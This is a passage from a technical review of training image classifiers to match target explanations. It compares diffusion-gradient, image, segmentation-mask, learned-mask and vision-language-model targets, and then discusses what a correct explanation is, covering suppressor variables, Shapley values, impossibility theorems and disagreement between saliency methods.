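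The target is therefore the diffusion model's gradient with the class label minus its gradient without the label. The subtraction removes changes that would make the picture more probable regardless of its class.

An example with one feature shows how this differs from the class-mean target. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. For the first class, the gradient of log p(x | c) is 1 − x, and the gradient of log p(x) is tanh(x) − x, so the difference is 1 − tanh(x), whereas the class-mean target is 1 − x.

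| Input x | Class-mean target | Difference of the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.005 |

At x = 3, the class-mean target points back towards the mean. Moving that way would make the input more typical of the first class but less certain to belong to it. The difference of the gradients is almost zero, because the class is already nearly certain.

The equation applies to noisy pictures, but the classifier receives clean ones. Ganz and colleagues assume that adding a certain amount of noise hardly changes the class probabilities. Too much noise makes the target unrelated to the particular image, while too little makes the two gradients almost identical and their difference look meaningless. In theory, less noise should bring the target closer to the correct gradient for the clean image. But a clear photograph of a horse is almost certainly a horse,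 so the correct gradient for "horse" is tiny, and errors in the diffusion model can easily be larger.

They chose a medium noise level, which gave targets that looked meaningful and fitted the image. The choice of noise level therefore depends partly on what looks plausible to a person, even though the derivation needs no human judgement.

### How much each target helped

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. The attack can change an image by up to 0.5 in 2-norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and adversarial training uses the same limit.

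| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Transformer, clean | Transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| One image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 78.1 | 15.5 |
| Class mean | 81.4 | 47.3 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 79.0 | 13.9 |
| Diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 85.8 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.8 | 60.8 | 72.8 | 43.0 |

On the ResNet-18, all four targets gave substantial protection without training on perturbed images, but they lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Adversarial training gave more protection and higher clean accuracy.

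The diffusion target did best on the transformer. Part of its lead may be due to the poor performance of adversarial training, which gave the transformer lower clean accuracy than standard training did. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the diffusion target also helped by regularising a flexible network on a small dataset. The result was similar on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. Accuracy under attack there was 66.0 percent with the diffusion target and 46.0 percent with adversarial training.

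How the diffusion target compares with adversarial training also depends on the attack. The ResNet-18 with the diffusion target reached 24.0 percent when the attack could change every pixel by up to 8 units out of 255, compared with 37.6 percent for a network trained against that attack. When the researchers doubled the permitted length from 0.5 to 1, the diffusion target gave 30.4 percent, and the network trained adversarially for a length of 0.5 gave 18.8 percent. They acknowledge that adversarial training for the larger length would do better there, but would greatly reduce clean accuracy.

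Training with precomputed targets was about twice as fast as adversarial training with a seven-step search. However, this comparison leaves out the diffusion model, which took several hours to train for CIFAR-10.

### Why such different targets worked

Ganz and colleagues also trained a small network on points that all lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, with the two classes alternating along it. With standard training, the network classified every clean test point correctly but none of the attacked ones. With nearest-neighbour targets, it again classified every clean point correctly, and its accuracy under attack was 75.5 percent. The attack was too weak to move a point along the line into a region of the other class, so it must have succeeded by moving points off the line.

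The training labels don't constrain the network's output off the line, so an ordinary network can have a large gradient pointing away from it. A nearest-neighbour target is the difference between two points on the line, so it always points along the line. From (10, 20) to (−10, −20), for instance, the target is (−20, −40). Training the network to match this target turns its gradient away from the direction in which the attack works.

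Something similar probably happens with photographs, which also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The vector from a horse photograph to a frog photograph, or to an average frog, consists of smooth patches of brighter and darker colour. It contains little of the fine pixel-by-pixel noise that attacks exploit. Srinivas and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2023, which *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) summarises. For an ideal classifier, having gradients that stay within the directions in which the relevant parts of real images vary is equivalent to being robust to changes outside those directions. (The 2026 paper also offers this as one reason why more robust classifiers leak more to attackers who try to reconstruct what the training images looked like.)

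If this explanation is right, a target can make a network more robust without identifying the correct evidence for a class. On the ResNet-18, an arbitrary frog picture worked about as well as the class average as the target, even though it doesn't correctly explain what makes something a frog.

A useful control would have been a representative from the wrong class, such as pointing the frog gradient at a truck. If that had also raised accuracy under attack to over 40 percent, the class content of the simple targets would hardly matter. Ganz and colleagues didn't test wrong or random targets, although Noack and colleagues had already found that scrambled maps could give some protection. The transformer results suggest that content matters, since the diffusion target did much better there than the other three, although its λ was also 30 times larger.

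Classifiers that make identical predictions can still have different targets. In the one-feature case above, the scores −½(x − 1)² and −½(x + 1)² for the two classes give exactly the same probabilities as the scores log p(c | x). At x = 3, the gradient of the first class's score is −2 in one version and 0.005 in the other. Only the difference between the class scores affects the prediction, so adding the same function to both scores changes their gradients but not the predictions. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) for the general result that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The explanation loss of Ganz and colleagues applies to the raw class scores, so some of its changes may not affect the network's predictions.

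### The image as its own target

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, used an even simpler target, the input image itself. They started from the observation that the gradients of robust networks resemble the image. Their aim was attribution robustness, and they justified the target with a bound. If g(x) is the input gradient for the correct class, then

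$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \;\le\; 2 \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \varepsilon$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the distance between the two maps is at most the sum of three distances: from the perturbed image's map to the perturbed image, from the perturbed image to the clean image, and from the clean image to its map. So if every map is close to its own image, two nearly identical images must have similar maps.

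The proof works for any reference picture that changes little when the input does. If every input had the same unrelated picture as its reference, the middle step would have zero length and the ε would disappear from the bound. The bound therefore explains why matching the image can stabilise a map, but it doesn't show that the image is the right target.

In practice, Singh and colleagues replaced this distance with a triplet loss, which compares the image x with two maps:

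$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g^{y}(x), x) - d(g^{i^*}(x), x)\big)\Big)$$

Here d is the cosine distance, gʸ is the map for the correct class, and g^{i\*} is the map for the highest-scoring wrong class. The loss falls as the correct class's map gets closer to the image relative to the other map. With distances of 0.4 and 0.9, it is log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between the distances, so distances of 0.9 and 1.4 give the same loss even though the correct class's map is much further from the image. Reducing this loss therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the bound.

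Each training step searches, with softplus in place of ReLU, for the perturbation that most increases the triplet loss. It then trains on the perturbed image with both the prediction loss and the triplet loss. Singh and colleagues compared several objectives on CIFAR-10. The intersection is for the top 100 pixels of integrated-gradients maps under attack, and all figures are percentages.

| Objective | Top-100 intersection | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
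|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 69.0 | 87.3 | 44.1 |
| Distance between clean and perturbed maps | 74.8 | 91.3 | 15.2 |
| Distance between map and image | 68.4 | 91.7 | 16.6 |
| Cosine distance between map and image | 91.3 | 89.2 | 36.0 |
| Triplet loss | 92.9 | 89.8 | 37.5 |

The full method produced much more stable maps than a clean-input target (the third row), but the full method used the cosine and the clean-input target used an ordinary distance. When both used an ordinary distance, the image did worse than the clean map. The big improvement came with the cosine, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the different scales of pixel values and gradients. The table can't show that the image is the better reference because it has no cosine version of the clean-input target.

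The advantage was smaller on other datasets. On photographs of house numbers, the intersection was 61.4 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for standard training, though Kendall's correlation improved more, from 0.57 to 0.73. On flowers, adversarial training was slightly ahead, at 80.8 percent against 79.8 percent.

The image is a reasonable guide when the object is the brightest thing in it, as with white digits on a black background. But if a dark bird appears against a bright sky, the target puts the largest scores on the sky. If the developer first subtracts the average pixel value, the bird gets large negative targets, and anything of medium brightness gets targets close to zero. The image also contains every shortcut, so a bright patch in the corner becomes part of the target. If a photograph labelled "dog" shows both a dog and a cat, the reference is the same for both classes, and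 the triplet loss pushes the map for "cat" away from the whole picture, including the cat.

Singh and colleagues also used their maps to draw boxes around birds in photographs of 200 species. Their training constrained the input gradient, and when they drew the boxes from that gradient with a ResNet-50, the share that overlapped the true box by at least half rose from 50.2 to 82.7 percent. When they drew the boxes from the same networks' class activation maps, which are coarse and similar to Grad-CAM's, the share fell slightly, from 60.4 to 58.9 percent. So the large gain may reflect a change in the gradient map more than a change in which part of the photograph the network uses.

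### Masks from a segmentation model

A developer can also use another model to generate the masks. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects in almost any photograph, but it doesn't identify which object the classifier has to recognise. Hong and colleagues show a picture of dogs in which SAM mostly marked the surroundings. In other pictures, its masks were fragmented or nearly empty.

They trained classifiers on the four photograph sources that make up a benchmark called VLCS and compared SAM's masks with two other targets. One was the brightness of each pixel, much like the image target of Singh and colleagues. The other came from ALIGN, their own method, which learns the mask along with the classifier. The accuracies in percent were:

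| Target | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 80.3 | 99.95 | 81.8 |
| SAM mask | 85.5 | 77.7 | 99.80 | 79.7 |
| Brightness | 86.9 | 78.8 | 99.86 | 80.1 |
| ALIGN | 86.9 | 80.2 | 99.98 | 82.5 |

The paper's text says that the SAM and brightness targets improved performance, but SAM's masks lowered accuracy on all four sources. The brightness targets tied with ALIGN on VOC2007 and lowered accuracy on the other three.

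Segmentation masks can work better when the segmentation model is given a description of the object. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to find the object that a phrase describes, using masks from SAM3-I, a segmentation model that takes both the phrase and the image as input. The overlap between the trained model's answer and the true object rose from 66.2 to 69.6 percent with these masks and to 73.4 percent with correct ones, so the SAM3-I masks gave nearly half the gain that correct masks did.

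### Learning the mask along with the classifier

ALIGN trains a second, much smaller network, the masker, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. If M is the mask and f_y the classifier's probability for the correct label, the masker's main loss is

$$\Big(f_y(x \odot M) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M)\big) - 1\Big)^2$$

This term is lowest when the classifier is certain of the label from the marked pixels alone and assigns it zero probability from the remaining pixels. Two further terms favour small, smooth masks. The classifier then trains on its prediction loss and an explanation loss that pushes its Grad-CAM map towards the mask. The two networks train alternately, with one fixed while the other learns.

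To test mask quality, Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside the mask and gave the resulting images to classifiers they had already trained. On VOC2007, an ordinary classifier was right 85.9 percent of the time with ALIGN's masks and 80.0 percent with SAM's. The same classifier reached 85.4 percent on unaltered images, so a mask that kept the entire picture would have done almost as well as ALIGN's. ALIGN's masker also has an advantage in this test because it learned to keep whatever helps a classifier predict the label.

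That is the source of the circularity. Suppose most of the dogs in the training photographs stand on grass. After its initial training, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when shown only the grass and 0.6 when shown only the dog. The loss is (0.9 − 0.6 − 1)² = 0.49 for a mask over the grass and (0.6 − 0.9 − 1)² = 1.69 for a mask over the dog. If the mask has to be small enough to cover only one of them, the masker will learn to select the grass, and the explanation loss will then push the classifier's map towards the grass.

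The labels don't correct this mistake, because grass predicts them too. The masker has no other information about what a dog is, so its mask is closer to a tidied-up version of the classifier's explanation than to an annotator's outline. Favouring small, smooth masks may help if the shortcut is spread over the background, but not if it is a coloured patch in the corner, which is small, smooth and highly predictive.

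The masker may be too simple to recognise objects. Hong and colleagues describe three blocks of layers. Two process areas of 3 by 3 pixels, and the last processes single pixels. If each block has one layer and none skips pixels, every mask value depends on an area of only 5 by 5 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. Such a network can detect colours and fine textures, but it can't distinguish a dog from a sofa of the same colour.

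Tests on new sources of photographs can show whether a method has stopped a network from relying on shortcuts. Hong and colleagues trained on each VLCS source in turn and tested on the other three, giving 12 combinations. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in eight but was worse than ordinary training in the other four. When trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, it reached 65.8 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for ordinary training.

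They repeated this with wildlife photographs from four fixed cameras, where each location has its own background. ALIGN was the most accurate method in one of the 12 combinations and beat ordinary training in six. It did better on AUC, with the best result in six. These results give little reason to think that a learned mask reliably removes background shortcuts, though they don't prove that the masks were circular. A dataset with a planted shortcut, like those in the fourth section, would be a more direct test.

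The targets of Ganz and colleagues have the same weakness, because they also come only from the training images and labels. If cows usually stand on grass, the average cow picture is green at the bottom. Even a perfect diffusion model would have this problem. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and an object feature and a patch feature each equal the label plus independent noise, with a variance of 1 for the object and 1/4 for the patch. The exact gradient of log p(c | x) is then four times as large for the patch as for the object, so the target gives the patch 80 percent of the attribution. This correctly reflects what predicts the label in these data, even if the patch is useless in another hospital.

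### Maps from a vision-language model

A target can rule out a shortcut only if it uses information from outside the training data. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) takes that information from a vision-language model trained on large collections of pictures and text. It applies the information to imitation learning, where a network learns to choose the same actions as an expert, such as a driver. A common shortcut here is to rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

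They made a target for each video frame as follows:

1. The vision-language model looks at a sample of frames, describes the task, and lists the objects that might appear.
2. A separate detector finds these objects in every frame and follows them over time.
3. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model sees the frame and the expert's action, and picks the objects that mattered for that action.
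4. A program places a soft spot on the centre of each chosen object and adds fainter, wider spots for its positions in the previous four frames.

A pedestrian on the road should count, for example, but one on the pavement usually shouldn't. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, \big\|(1 - g) \odot \psi^2\big\|_2$$

where g is the map, with values from 0 to 1, and ψ is the network's activations at its last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image. The loss penalises activity outside the spots and needs no second differentiation.

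In a driving simulator, this raised the driving score, which combines success, safety and efficiency, from 47.8 to 62.4 percent on routes from the training data and from 12.2 to 30.2 percent on new routes. It scored about two points higher than the best method that used recordings of human gaze, but with 20 drives per method and standard errors of around three or four points, that lead could easily be due to chance.

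The choice of objects can't account for all of the improvement, because without the spots from earlier frames the scores were 49.8 and 16.0 percent, not far above ordinary imitation. Those spots may help by filling in for objects that the detector misses in a single frame, but they also enlarge the area that the network can use freely.

The researchers then planted a shortcut by drawing icons of the driver's braking and steering at the top of each frame. AutoFocus-IL was still the best method, but its score on the training routes fell from 62.4 percent to 44.7, so the map apparently didn't remove the whole effect of the icons. They also tested a real robot arm with irrelevant objects in the background. After training with AutoFocus-IL, the robot lifted a carrot in seven of ten attempts, compared with one of ten after ordinary training, and pulled a pot in six of ten, compared with none.

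This kind of target is less circular than a learned mask because the vision-language model didn't learn what matters from these demonstrations. But the model is given the expert's action before it chooses the objects. If the driver brakes for a reason that isn't visible in the frame, the model may pick a nearby car as a plausible cause, and the driving network will learn to attend to the car. The choice also stays the same until an object appears or disappears, so a pedestrian already in view may remain outside the map after stepping off the pavement. The method also needed some extra training, because the detector couldn't find the robot's gripper and the researchers had to fine-tune another one for it.

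*Learning to Look* (2025) takes its targets from a vision-language model's attention maps, and its method does well on handwritten digits with colour or grey-square shortcuts. The paper warns that the vision-language model may introduce its own biases and suggests using several models as teachers. That would help only if the teachers don't all make the same mistakes, which is uncertain for models trained on similar pictures and captions.

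*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) also automates annotation, using GPT-4o-mini and the segmentation model SAM 3. It argues that the resulting masks show where the classifier should look without revealing the class, so the classifier must still learn the distinguishing features from the labels. This keeps the segmentation model's class predictions out of training, but the classifier can still use a shortcut inside the mask, such as a tint on the object.

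## What a correct explanation would be

The targets in the earlier sections came from annotators, physics, other networks and the training data. There was a reason to think each target picked out the right features, but those reasons depend on different standards of correctness. A correct target might show what a person would point to, what causes the label in the world, what an ideal classifier would respond to, what the trained model relies on, or what several saliency methods agree on.

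These standards can conflict even on a very simple problem. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it accounts for the patient's age.

Suppose the label y is 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the others. Blood pressure, on a suitable scale, is x₁ = y + h₁, and age is x₂ = h₂. h₁ and h₂ follow normal distributions with variance 1, are independent of the label, and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The best possible classifier uses the sign of x₁ − 0.9x₂, because subtracting 0.9x₂ removes most of the noise from the blood pressure. It is right 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for a classifier that uses blood pressure alone.

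| Standard | Answer in this example | Can a developer fix it before training? |
|---|---|---|
| What a person would point to | Blood pressure | Yes |
| What causes the disease | Neither feature | Yes |
| What the ideal classifier responds to | Both, in the ratio 1 to −0.9 | Yes, with enough knowledge of the data |
| What the model relies on | Depends on the trained model | No |
| What saliency methods agree on | Depends on the trained model | No |

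### Useful features that are unrelated to the label

Age in this example is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but improves the prediction when combined with another feature. Input gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give such features nonzero scores. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure because people who see a high score assume that the feature is related to the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a similar example to argue against treating faithfulness as a substitute for correctness.

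Whether the score for age is an error depends on the question. A doctor who wants to learn about the disease could conclude from the negative score that old age protects against it, which is false. But someone who wants to know what the model computes gets the right answer. If we raise the age in the patient's record and leave the blood pressure alone, the output falls. (If the patient really grows older, blood pressure rises too, and the two effects roughly cancel.)

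A supplied target would probably mark only blood pressure. A strong penalty on the gradient for age would then lower accuracy by about 15 points, even though age isn't a shortcut. Something similar could happen with photographs. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather can be suppressors, and a classifier may need the background to judge the light on the object. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

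The causal standard instead fails to credit inputs that are effects of the disease. If the disease raises blood pressure, a drug that lowered blood pressure would change the model's output without curing the disease. The shadow on a chest X-ray is likewise an effect of pneumonia, so a strictly causal target would give every pixel a score of zero.

A looser version accepts any feature that a known mechanism links to the label, whether as its cause or its effect. The stress around a crack tip, which Talies and colleagues used as a target, meets this standard. A mechanism is more likely than a correlation to hold in new data, which is a good reason to prefer such targets, though they would still leave out age.

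### Why a faithful target cannot be fixed in advance

A faithful map describes a network with particular weights, which don't exist before training. A developer could still work out the map in advance if the data allowed only one way to predict the label accurately, but the data usually allow many.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the explanations of models that made the same predictions, using 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, the models' three most important features differed by at least one. In a case study of 200 people from census data for whom logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, made the same prediction, the top three features differed for 99.5 percent. For some people, sex was among the top three for only one model, which could change the result of a fairness audit.

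Retraining the same kind of model can change the explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies rankings of how important each feature is to a model overall. If two features are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies more on the second. No single ranking can be faithful to both models, so a ranking method must give each model a different ranking, misdescribe one of them, or rank the features as tied. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the importance scores from at least 25 models, which gives a stable ranking with ties between interchangeable features. However, the average describes the group of models and may not match how any single model in it works.

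A target that a developer fixes before training therefore specifies what the network should use, rather than describing what it does use. Many networks fit the data, and training selects one that comes close to the target.

The saliency method still has to be faithful, because matching the target means little if the map doesn't show what the network uses.

Using the network's own faithful map as the target does not solve the problem either. The distance between a map and itself is zero for every network, so the explanation loss would have no effect. A clean-input target has an effect only because the loss then compares maps at two different inputs.

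### Masking the inputs instead

If a developer knows which features the network should use, deleting the others from the input may seem simpler than training the network to match a target explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues' results support this objection, since adding masked images to the training data generally improved accuracy more than constraining the explanation map did.

Annotations cover only the training data, so the network must learn to ignore the background in new photographs that nobody has outlined. This is a good argument against masking every input, which would require an annotator or a reliable segmentation model for each new photograph. It isn't an argument against masking only during training, because a network that trains on both masked and full images needs no masks afterwards.

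An explanation loss is more useful when the developer's knowledge can't be expressed as a list of features to keep. In the blood pressure example, deleting age would discard useful information, but keeping it would let the network use age in any way. A target of (1, −0.9) specifies how the network should use it. Diffusion-based gradients also contain this kind of information. Developers rarely know this much about photographs unless they get the information from another model.

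### The gradient of an ideal classifier

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes what the gradient of an ideal classifier would look like. The ideal classifier is the Bayes-optimal one, which gives the exact probability of each class for every input.

Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they fill only a thin region of the space of possible images. Srinivas and colleagues call this region the data manifold. For very small noise, a model is insensitive to movements off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. This is the exact form of the link between robustness and gradients mentioned in the previous section.

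For example, suppose there are two features, real inputs vary only in the first, and the model's gradient is (3, 1). The squared length of the gradient is 10, of which 1 comes from the second feature, so the off-manifold share is 10 percent. Noise gives the same share: adding small random noise to only the second feature produces 10 percent of the expected squared change in the output that adding it to both features does.

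They then divide each image into a distractor, which is the largest part of the image that is statistically independent of the label, and a signal, which is the rest. In photographs of cats and dogs where the background is unrelated to the animal, the animal is the signal. According to their second theorem, the ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor, so it would highlight the animal without an annotator's help.

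The blood pressure example shows that this theorem needs a stronger condition. Age is independent of the disease, so it counts as a distractor under the paper's definition, but the ideal classifier's gradient is proportional to (1, −0.9), so its gradient on age is not zero. The gradient on a distractor is guaranteed to be zero only if the distractor adds no information about the label once the signal is known. A background that reveals the lighting could fail this condition.

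Shortcuts in the data also count as signal, so the ideal classifier responds to them, as a perfect diffusion model would. Srinivas and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the background has no spurious correlation with the label, but developers who worry about shortcuts can't assume that. The division into signal and distractor can also be useless, as in a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, where the whole image helps to predict the class.

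In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues tested whether robust training brings a network closer to this ideal. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and then measured how CIFAR-10 classifiers responded to noise along the manifold and off it. As they made the robust training stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. The penalty on the input gradient, one of their training methods, suggests why. It has two parts:

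$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

A network has to respond to differences between real images to classify them, so reducing the first part raises the prediction loss, while reducing the second part doesn't.

Even stronger training also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, and accuracy fell. The gradients looked most like a diffusion model's when the training strength was intermediate. This may explain why Margeloiu and colleagues found clear maps with moderate adversarial training and noisy ones with strong adversarial training. It also suggests that a robust teacher can be chosen without asking people which map looks best, by strengthening the training until off-manifold sensitivity is low and stopping before accuracy drops sharply.

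However, when comparing networks with a diffusion model, Srinivas and colleagues used the diffusion model's gradient of log p(x | y) without subtracting its gradient of log p(x), so the reference covers the background too. A close match therefore doesn't show that a network's gradient picks out the signal. They tested that separately by adding the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This is encouraging, but real backgrounds are much harder to separate from the object.

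### Several correct maps for one model

Even complete knowledge of a model may not give a single correct map. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features, x₁ and x₂, is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input being explained, both features are 1, and the baseline for both is 0.

**Removing one feature** doesn't change the output, because the other feature still makes it 1. The scores, which measure the effect of removing each feature alone, are (0, 0).

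**Shapley values** average each feature's contribution over every order in which we could add the features to the baseline. If Ω is the set of all n features and F(P) is the output when only the features in P are present, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{P \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|P|!\,(n-|P|-1)!}{n!}\big[F(P \cup \{i\}) - F(P)\big]$$

Whichever feature we add first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so the scores are (½, ½). These scores divide the credit for the output between the features.

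**A smallest sufficient set** contains just enough features to produce the output. Either feature alone is enough, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct explanations under this definition.

The choice matters in training because different models can have the same map. The table compares four models, all of which output 1 when both features are 1:

| Model | Removing one feature | Shapley values | Smallest sufficient set |
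|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| x₁ alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Suppose a scan shows two signs of a disease, either of which is enough for a diagnosis, and a doctor marks both. If the developer turns the marks into the target (1, 1) and computes the network's map by removing features, the explanation loss favours the model "x₁ and x₂". A network that learned this model would miss patients with only one sign. With Shapley values and a target of (½, ½), the loss at this input is zero for the first three models, so it doesn't distinguish the correct model from the other two. The doctor marked the right features, but the marks don't specify what the target values should measure.

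### What a score leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about saliency methods that follow two rules. The first is that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. The second applies to models that just add up a separate function of each feature, and requires each feature's score to depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, follow both rules. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that the two rules can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

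The problem arises even in models with one feature, x. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model outputs x. The second outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature gets a score of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in a sufficiently flexible class of models, such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near the input. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide whether a model is sensitive to a watermark. The sensitivity of this test is the chance that it detects a model that responds to the watermark, and its specificity is the chance that it clears a model that doesn't, each measured on the model where the test does worst. The theorem says that

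$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 50 percent for each.

This is a worst case, and networks trained on real data might be easier to explain. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores predicted what happens when a feature moves by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test is rather harsh because it treats each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people read saliency maps by region.

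Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then testing the model directly. If we know a limit on how fast the output can change, trying enough values of a feature will reveal any substantial dependence on that feature. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations detect a dependence more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

The theorem is less of a problem for training than for a person reading one map. A score of zero at a single input proves little. For example, |x − 0.5| has the same value at 0 and 1, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give x a score of zero at x = 1, even though the slope there is 1. But an explanation loss applies to many training inputs, and if the score were zero for every x between 0 and 1, the output would have to be constant over that range. The output can still vary at values missing from the training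 data, such as the intermediate brightnesses of a patch that is always fully dark or fully bright.

### Agreement between saliency methods

Developers who don't know which explanation method to believe often use several. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always did this, and 21 said they often found that the methods disagreed. When the researchers later showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

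Disagreement varied a lot. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the linear model 2x₁ + x₂, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the input gradient is (2, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. Integrated gradients give (2, 3), which ranks the second higher, because it contributed more to the output even though the output is more sensitive to the first. Krishna and colleagues found the same division on tabular data. Input gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied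 by the input, but the two groups disagreed.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces further disagreements to how a method fills in missing features and how it handles interactions between features. In one example, x₄ enters the model only through the term 2x₄. A method that fills in missing features independently of the others recovers exactly this term, while one that accounts for the correlation between x₃ and x₄ also includes some of x₃'s effect in the explanation for x₄.

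Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to make explanation methods agree, which requires no annotations. Their explanation loss encourages the input-gradient and integrated-gradients maps to have correlated scores and rankings. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not use, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. Accuracy fell somewhat but stayed well above a linear model's on all three of their datasets.

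A network might achieve agreement by making all its maps uninformative. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and counted how often one appeared among the top five features. After training for agreement, this rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent for LIME on electricity data and from 43.1 to less than 1 percent for SmoothGrad on bank data, so the training had not made the maps arbitrary.

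Like stability, though, agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut. If a network relied entirely on one coloured patch, the methods would all tend to rank that patch first. Random features can't test for this because, unlike a shortcut, they don't predict the label. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, notes that strong disagreement is a useful warning but that methods in close agreement can all be wrong.

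### Datasets with a known answer

Researchers often test saliency methods on data for which they think they know the correct map. They may paste an irrelevant object into each image and count the map as wrong if it highlights that object. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, argue that this assumes the network has learned to ignore the pasted object. If it hasn't, a faithful map will highlight the object and fail the test, while a map that wrongly omits it will pass. They conclude that, strictly speaking, nobody can annotate the correct explanation of a network.

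The objection is more serious for some datasets than for others. If the planted feature is the only one that predicts the label, an accurate network must use it, but may not use all of it. For example, if the feature is a square of 16 identical pixels, one pixel is enough, so it is again unclear how to divide the credit. If an object and a shortcut both predict the label, the researcher has to test the network on each separately, as Dembinsky and colleagues did.

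The linear datasets in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* have a different kind of known answer, in which a feature counts as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label. On such data, a method that correctly reported the weights x₁ − 0.9x₂ would score lower for including x₂. The benchmark tests whether a map identifies the features related to the label, so a low score isn't evidence that the map misdescribes the model.

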